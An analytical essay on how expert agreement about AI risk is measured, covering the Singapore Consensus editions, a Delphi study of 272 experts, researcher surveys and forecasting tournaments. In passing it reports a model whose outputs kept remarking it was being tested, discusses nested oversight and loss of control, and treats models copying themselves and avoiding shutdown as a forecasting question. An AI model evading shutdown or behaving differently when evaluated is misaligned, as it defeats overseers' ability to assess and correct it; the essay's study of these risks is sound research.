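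*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes much the same procedure, with a steering committee of 14. The organisers don't explain in either edition how they chose the participants or who decided when comments conflicted. The Singapore Consensus also gives contributors no place to record a differing view, whereas the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' answers, and a member of the International AI Safety Report's panel can ask for a footnote.

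Being listed therefore commits a contributor to very little. The list consists of people who attended and contributed to the process, and a note says they did so in their individual capacities. An OpenAI employee on the list could comment on the draft, but her listing doesn't mean that she agrees with every item or that OpenAI agrees with the draft. Tegmark drew a stronger conclusion when he told Euronews that governments and technology companies had a consensus on AI safety, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent people to Singapore.

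"Consensus" here means broad agreement, as judged by the text's writers. On its website, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the SCAI conference describes the first edition as aiming to "demonstrate substantial consensus". Writers with that aim have little reason to look for topics that divided the participants.

### How disagreement becomes a research topic

The 2025 edition's section on loss of control shows the method most clearly. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on the three camps that disagree about how likely loss of control is. They argue that this disagreement shows a need for better ways to assess the risk, and do not try to decide which camp is right.

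The Singapore Consensus suggests, among other things, estimating how likely the most promising methods for controlling AI are to work. Its example is nested oversight, in which a weaker AI system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check one that is stronger still. If a chain has three such checks that each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 73 per cent of the time. Someone who fears losing control of AI would want to know the real figure before relying on the method, and a sceptic might want it too, expecting it to be reassuring.

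Agreeing to run a test does not mean that its result will bring the two together. Imagine a test that gives a warning in 80 per cent of cases where a type of AI system would really escape control, and a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where it would not. A sceptic starts with a probability of 1 per cent and a worried expert with 40 per cent. If both update correctly by Bayes' rule, they end up here:

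| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | 40% |
| After a warning | 7% | 84% |
| After no warning | 0.2% | 13% |

Both move in the same direction, but a warning leaves them 77 percentage points apart, up from 39. Several independent tests would eventually bring them together, provided they also agreed on how reliable the tests were.

That is difficult for current AI models. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, could not reliably conclude whether one version of Claude was safe, because its output so often included remarks that it was being tested. The two experts could then disagree about the 80 per cent in the example.

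If researchers found that nested oversight works 73 per cent of the time, someone would still have to decide whether that was good enough, whether companies should wait for something better, and who could make them wait. These are policy questions, and both editions exclude research on AI policy. The figure also wouldn't show how likely a company is to build a system that needs such oversight, or to use the oversight if it does.

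People who agree that a research question matters can still disagree about whether to fund work on it, because some research could do harm. Song and colleagues note that methods for drawing out more of a model's dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also warned that work on overseeing very capable AI could help companies build systems too powerful for people to monitor. They caution against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify research that does not improve it on balance.

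### What changed in 2026

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | more than 100, from 11 countries | more than 100, from 13 countries |
| Main areas | assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling them after release | the same three, plus society's resilience |
| Likelihood of loss of control | experts disagree widely | passage on expert disagreement removed |
| Studying models' inner workings | "uniquely" allows assessment of what happens inside a model | unclear whether it has unique practical value |
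| Safety features in chips | could report what is running and block unauthorised jobs | could prove what is running without revealing secrets |
| Additions | | a note on seven policy areas and a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents |

Resilience grew from a single paragraph in 2025 to a chapter in the second edition because incidents had multiplied and safeguards kept failing. Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, and developers cannot recall them, so research on limiting the damage matters more for these models. The second edition no longer has separate sections on the science of measuring AI risks or on the deliberately flawed models that researchers build to test safety methods. It also no longer has the passage on corrigibility, research on getting AI systems to accept correction and shutdown, though "interruptibility" is one of the ten principles for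 agents.

Some of the rewording makes the text more informative, because admitting that a popular research field may have little practical value is harder than adding another field to the list. The new passage on chips should also be easier for rival countries to accept, since hardware that proves a claim is less threatening than hardware that can stop a customer's work.

The removal of the passage on expert disagreement is a loss, because experts still disagreed about loss of control. In September 2026 the UN panel still described opposite views on the worst outcomes. The 2026 edition, however, makes more predictions of its own. It states that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years" and mentions "credible fears" that some AI systems will soon spread through the internet like an invasive species. Agreement on research does not support these statements,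 since a contributor can want better screening of DNA orders without expecting an attack next year.

It is hard to tell whether agreement widened between the two editions. The 2026 list of contributors adds employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, which had nobody on the 2025 list. That is a gain for a document meant to encourage cooperation between rivals. But only about a third of the people named in 2025 appear again in 2026, so the lists do not show the same group coming closer together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, which both work on the danger of losing control of AI, had people on the first list but not the second. Neither list includes Arvind Narayanan or Yann LeCun, two of the best-known sceptics. People who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI safety probably already think the subject is worth researching.

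### The proposal for NeurIPS

Rishi Bommasani's proposal that the NeurIPS conference should lead scientific consensus on AI policy would involve many more researchers. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials:

- A standing working group of leading researchers and AI policy specialists would work throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
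- A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views, explain why studies conflict or propose ways to reach agreement.
- A debate in the main programme would address a disputed question, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

He would start with questions that laws already depend on. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest models to use state-of-the-art tests, but researchers have not agreed which tests those are. They also disagree about whether a law should single out models by the computing power used to train them, as President Biden's executive order did with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Some defend such thresholds, some think they measure risk badly, and others would use them only alongside other criteria.

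Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided to reach consensus. He notes that some think AI will replace all human labour by 2027, while others think it is an important but normal technology. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first and reached consensus through sustained effort. This shows that early division need not last, but climate scientists could check their theories against temperature records. Their disagreement about climate sensitivity in 2013 narrowed because later research explained the conflicting results. AI researchers have far less evidence for checking claims about the dangers of future systems.

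He also argues that people with opposing views can agree on some things, such as the need for better measurement, and on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, many experts accept that the risk of releasing an open model should be judged by what it adds to the means people already have, though they disagree about how much that is. The Singapore meetings support his argument. But in each case the agreement is about how to study a risk rather than how large it is. Bommasani acknowledges that seeking consensus can play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about those outcomes. His plan therefore looks more promising for choosing tests than for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

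The surveys may be the most valuable part. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's brief describe camps without giving their sizes, and a survey would at least count how many respondents hold each view. Repeating it after the debate would show whether any respondents had changed their minds.

The influence of the AI industry is a bigger obstacle than Bommasani suggests. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the industry's money, but thinks the conference could manage this dependence in much the same way as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. However, a conference cannot exclude a large part of its audience from a debate about regulating their employers the way it can exclude a reviewer from a paper.

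### Is the agreement cheap?

A list of research topics is easy to agree on because adding another topic takes nothing away from the rest. The 2026 edition presents this as an advantage, stating that agreement on research serves every party at "little to no competitive cost". Contributors would have to give something up only if they ranked the topics or divided a budget among them. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the Consensus contains the problems considered highest priority, but Bengio and colleagues concede in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise them. A ministry that can afford research in only three of the seven policy areas could not use the document to decide which three to fund.

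Researchers may even benefit from a call for more research. As an example, the 2025 edition recommends a study of nested oversight by Tegmark and three colleagues, two of whom also contributed to the edition. Both editions suggest research on "Scientist AI", Bengio's own proposal for a system that would predict which of another AI's actions were dangerous and block them. These may be good ideas, and the people who know a field best usually work in it. But researchers' support for more work on their own ideas is weak evidence that the work deserves funding.

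Framing the priorities as research can let companies postpone concessions. Both editions call for secure ways to let outsiders examine AI models, and the 2026 edition adds ways to inform authorities about models that companies use only internally. A company can study how to open a model to inspectors safely without making the concession of opening it, and an employee speaking only for herself can support such research without committing her company to anything.

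The criticism is strongest where the science is already good enough and more research would not remove the remaining obstacles. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that for child sexual abuse material the main challenges are setting common standards and getting companies to use the tools.

Even an easily reached agreement on research priorities can be useful. American and Chinese researchers who share a vocabulary and a list of open problems can work together more easily, and funders can see which topics have support in both countries. Teo mentioned "offers of funding" for research that the Consensus prioritises, but did not name a funder or an amount.

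Sharing the filters that remove abuse images and instructions for biological weapons from training data would be a modest test of the companies' commitment, since it takes more effort than sending someone to Singapore. Bengio and colleagues point out that such filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having this material in its data.

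## A Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to say how large each of 24 AI risks was, which contributors to the Singapore Consensus did not have to do. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire several times and see the group's anonymous answers in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are the kind of numbers that the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel left out, although a group's average can easily mislead.

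### How the Delphi method works

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to obtain a reliable group judgement where data were missing, according to Khodyakov (2023). They distrusted ordinary meetings because studies had found that the person who talks most tends to sway a group's discussion, whether or not they know much about the problem, and that pressure to agree favours compromise. RAND therefore seated the participants in its experiments in separate cubicles, as shown in *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, a photograph from the INFORMS archives.

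*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes the basic Delphi procedure. Each expert answers alone, and nobody learns who gave which answer. The organisers summarise the answers, send the summary to everyone and ask the questions again. At the end they express the group's opinion as a statistic, such as the median (the middle answer when all are put in order). Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without knowing it, and the famous one can change their answer without embarrassment.

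The organisers also need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, continue until the answers hardly change, or continue until enough experts agree. The last rule is the riskiest because it makes agreement a condition for finishing.

In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer described an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Dalkey found that opinions usually converge in this way, but convergence does not show that the group is right, and nobody could check these estimates.

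Critics have long objected that the method produces conformity. Anonymity prevents experts from deferring to prominent people, but they can still defer to the majority. An expert who sees that most of the others answered 10 per cent may move towards that figure because of their reasons, or just to avoid standing apart. In later RAND experiments with factual questions, feedback improved the group's answer more often than not. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) still called the conventional method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and argued for replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal exercise.

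### Who took part

Saeri and colleagues invited conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and approached professional networks. They also asked participants to nominate colleagues and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may worry more about AI than their colleagues do.

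The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those whose region is known were in North America or Europe, and only two were in Africa. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, while about 5 per cent worked in government and 4 per cent at leading AI companies. The experts included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. Two of its employees are among the paper's authors. Burnham puts the number of authors at 188 in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Many of them were also participants.

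The study had three rounds, one a month from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and other experts' comments, with summaries written by a language model. Saeri and colleagues give no stopping rule beyond the three rounds.

### The risks and the scale

The list of risks came from an earlier MIT project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists into 24 types. These types range from discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud to environmental harm, the concentration of power and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which was 163 experts for lack of transparency but only 34 for environmental harm.

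For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The scale covers ten areas of harm, two of which are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none to minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
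| 4. Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

A loss of $50 billion does not fall into any of the study's severity levels. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the lower limit for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

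The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The questionnaire did not specify these efforts, so one expert may have imagined better security at AI companies and another an international treaty.

### What the experts answered

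These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
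| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent, and no risk fell below 5 per cent. The risk closest to loss of control, AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent.

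It would be wrong to combine these figures because the risk categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the risks up for this reason. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent, but that calculation does not apply to overlapping categories.

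The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at only 27 per cent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity, so a government's priorities would depend on which question it used.

The 24 risks said to exceed 5 per cent include harm to AI systems themselves. The percentage for this risk means little because the scale did not cover such harm and the experts interpreted the question in different ways. For these reasons, Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts.

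### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's definition of "catastrophic" covers very different events. One expert treated the threshold of $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year and wrote that scams using AI already exceeded it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, this would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was better off. Road traffic would also count every year if its deaths were added together, because crashes kill about 1.2 million people worldwide. Other experts may have pictured a single disaster.

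The 21.5 per cent average for dangerous capabilities is therefore not the probability of a million deaths, and it does not show how much of the estimate reflects financial losses. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear or aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable. That comparison fits an engineered pandemic better than the total cost of many small frauds.

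The experts also lacked a common baseline. One asked whether to count all the harm from an unfair algorithm or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants. If their insurance does not cover the more accurate blood test, they might fare no better without the formula. Vasco Grilo, a reader commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the study, similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might have become associated with existing risks.

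### What a median conceals

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' median scores for expected harm cluster around "substantial", while their probabilities for a catastrophe differ sharply. In this invented example, everyone within a group gives the same answer:

| Level | Assumed deaths | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Minor | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Substantial | 50 | 50% | 50% |
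| Severe | 10,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Catastrophic | 2 million | 0% | 10% |
| **Median level** | | substantial | substantial |
| **Mean severity (1–5)** | | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| **Expected deaths** | | 2,025 | 201,025 |

Expected deaths are the sum of each level's deaths multiplied by its probability. Group B expects about a hundred times as many deaths as group A, although the median is the same and the mean severity is almost the same. The mean doesn't reflect this difference because the step from severe to catastrophic counts no more than the step from negligible to minor. The study ranks risks by mean severity, so its ranking gives the worst outcomes little weight. For example, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean severity of 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ by five percentage points.

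If the two groups were the same size, their average probability of a catastrophe would be 5 per cent, which nobody in either group believes. Someone who read only the average could not tell this panel from one in which everyone said 5 per cent.

The interval around the study's average gives a rough indication of how much the experts' answers varied. For dangerous capabilities, the average is 21.5 per cent and the interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent. If most of the 120 experts who claimed to know about this risk rated it, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer less than zero, many experts probably gave figures well below the average, while a smaller number gave much higher ones. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can examine the spread.

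The results do not show how accurate the experts are. Saeri and colleagues gave every answer equal weight and did not test whether the experts could judge their own uncertainty. Glaciologists in the ice-sheet workshops had taken such a test.

### Agreement on vulnerability and responsibility

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies.

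For these ratings, "consensus" means that at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and that a minimum share were exactly on it. That share is more than 60 per cent in the paper's methods section but more than 50 per cent in a supplement, and the chart captions mention only the first condition. If 55 of 100 experts answered 4, 38 answered 5 and seven answered 2, there would be a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section.

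Ratings reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The second condition could explain part of this gap, because a median of 5 requires about half or more of the experts to choose 5, while a median of 3 is possible even if very few chose 3.

Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement over vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risk. They call the disagreement over responsibility largely normative. Data cannot settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for harm caused by its customers' AI agents.

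The experts' comments show that many of these disputes were also about concepts. One wrote that attacks on AI systems harm users, but that only the companies building and running the systems are exposed to the attack itself. Another thought regulators were no more responsible for AI fraud than judges are for crime, since their job is to make others act. Both might have agreed with their colleagues on the facts and still given different ratings. The responsibility rating also combined an actor's duty to act, its ability to act, and its part in causing the harm. Of these, only duty is clearly a question of values. An expert who gave governments a 2 might have thought they had no duty to act, or only that they were incompetent.

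### Did the experts change their minds?

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds, which would be the most direct evidence of whether experts conformed to the group. Some experts did change their answers. After reading other comments, one raised their rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly". The expert who compared regulators with judges kept their rating of "minimally responsible".

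Even figures on how much experts changed their ratings between rounds would be hard to interpret. The questionnaire filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically to save time, so an unchanged rating could reflect a firm opinion or a lack of time to reconsider. The wide spread of answers about catastrophe does suggest that the feedback did not push everyone towards the middle.

### One-off surveys and the wording of questions

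A conventional survey avoids group pressure by asking everyone once. In the best-known example, from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They came from the whole field, whereas the Delphi panellists work on AI risk. Only about 15 per cent of those contacted answered, so the survey had its own self-selection problem.

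Grace and colleagues worded some questions differently for different respondents, and the wording had a large effect on the answers. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

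The answers about extinction were inconsistent too. One group of researchers was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. A different group was asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways the outcome could happen. The means were higher, at 16 and 19 per cent respectively, because some researchers gave very high figures.

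These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The forecast for machines doing every task was already 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. The lesson about wording remains relevant. After seeing other people's comments, one of the 272 experts was still asking which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, even though a Delphi study can in principle clear up misunderstandings by showing experts each other's reasons.

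The Delphi study gave every expert the same wording, so it could not measure how much the wording affected their answers. A future study could define a catastrophe as a million deaths for half the panel and as a loss of $100 billion for the other half. The difference between the two groups' estimates would show how far a figure such as 21.5 per cent reflects expectations of mass death rather than financial losses.

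## Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations on AI risk

In the Delphi study, experts could read one another's comments but gained nothing by being accurate or changing anyone's mind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that offered money for both. Neither side persuaded the other, so the institute spent two months with 22 people with opposing views on AI, looking for evidence that would narrow their disagreement.

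### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The rest were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions. Those competitions covered topics like foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than two years ahead, while this tournament covered the risk of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

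Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together.
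4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage, which came to more than five million words.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for distant dates. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. The institute gave prizes for good explanations too. In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. But Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

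These are the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes cases with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
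| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004 per cent, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which suggests that the gap on AI is not just a result of experts handling small probabilities badly. Unlike extinction from AI, these natural risks have base rates.

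Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks.

### Why few minds changed

The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is a clearer mistake than the forecasts, which are weak evidence of bias because people who sincerely expect the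 danger to come later would make the same ones.

Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had been in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waited more than a week for feedback. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. According to figures readers quoted from the full report, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The experts' median may therefore be higher than that of a representative sample of their fields.

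The wording of a question can also greatly change estimates of small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, people estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

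### Eight weeks with the other side

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change either side's mind. The institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

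The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The sceptics could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" before 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economic output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

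| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The gap narrowed by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Arguments from the other side account for only part of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Because the institute chose participants for their disagreement, the size of the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general.

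### How to score a crux

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would move two disagreeing parties closer together. The questions had to resolve by 2030, so that people could learn from the answers before it was too late. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each. Participants then spent about an hour each on the most promising ones.

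Scoring a question takes three probabilities from each person: the probability of a catastrophe, the probability that the answer to the question will be yes, and the probability of a catastrophe if it is. The probability of a catastrophe if the answer is no follows from these. Take two invented forecasters and the question of whether a safety test will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030:

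| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, as of today | 20% | 1% |
| The test finds the ability | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if it does | 30% | 5.5% |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 10% | 0.5% |

The worried forecaster's last figure is (20 − 0.5 × 30) / 0.5 = 10 per cent.

One score measures how informative the question is for each person, as the share of their uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty, which fits the institute's published examples, is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe. It is 1 when *p* is 50 per cent and 0 when the person is certain. The worried forecaster's uncertainty is 0.72 today. It would be 0.88 after a yes and 0.47 after a no, which averages 0.675, so the expected reduction is about 6.5 per cent. For the sceptic, it is 11 per cent. Learning for certain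 whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of a person's uncertainty.

Some questions score zero because the answer would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would play a large part in the most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate of the risk from AI was 3 per cent whether or not this happened.

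A second score measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The invented forecasters are 19 percentage points apart today. They would be 24.5 points apart if the test found the ability and 9.5 points apart if it did not. The expected gap is 17 points using the worried forecaster's odds for the test and 11 points using the sceptic's. A consistent forecaster expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, so each expects the narrowing to come from changes in the other's forecast. A crux therefore has to be something the two sides forecast differently, because if both had given the test the same odds, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points, provided that the worried forecaster remained the more worried of the two after either result.

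One of the best cruxes was whether the non-profit evaluator METR, or a similar body, would conclude before 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent. Karger said the sceptics gave a finding that models had these abilities about a 1 per cent chance, and that it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Without such a finding, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09 per cent. Most of the expected narrowing would come from concerned participants who had expected the abilities to appear by then.

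The 2026 Hugging Face incident probably does not settle this question by itself, because people did stop the agents.

No single short-term question explained more than about 5 to 10 per cent of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, so a combination of answers could explain more. They also point out that a sceptic whose estimate starts at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance that it will ever rise above 1 per cent.

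### Which explanations of the gap survived

The institute considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against one of them, misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments. For example, concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics correctly reported that concerned participants thought giving AI the right goals was a difficult technical problem. However, some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without fully appreciating why others find it persuasive.

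Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement between the two groups. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. A breakthrough in safety research might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views.

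Different time horizons explained the disagreement better. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 per cent for the concerned group and 90 per cent for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent.

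That near-agreement is less impressive than it looks because the thousand-year question both allowed much more time and counted outcomes short of an existential catastrophe, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable. If the sceptics had spread their 30 per cent evenly over the thousand years, about 2 per cent would fall before 2100, almost twenty times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the broader definition or from sceptics who expect most of the danger after 2100.

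The definition alone does not explain the gap. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100, the median answer was 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent among the sceptics.

The results were also consistent with the remaining explanation, that the two groups had different worldviews. Sceptics started from the premise that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Each side also thought the other's outcome required a long series of unlikely events. The sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group listed what would have to go right for it to survive. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while concerned participants gave them more weight. This resembles Fogelin's deep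 disagreement, though not completely, since the sceptics said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated the dangerous abilities.

Both groups also seem to rely on their peers' judgment. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because people they trust would probably change their minds in response to important new evidence, but conformity could also explain the result.

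Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

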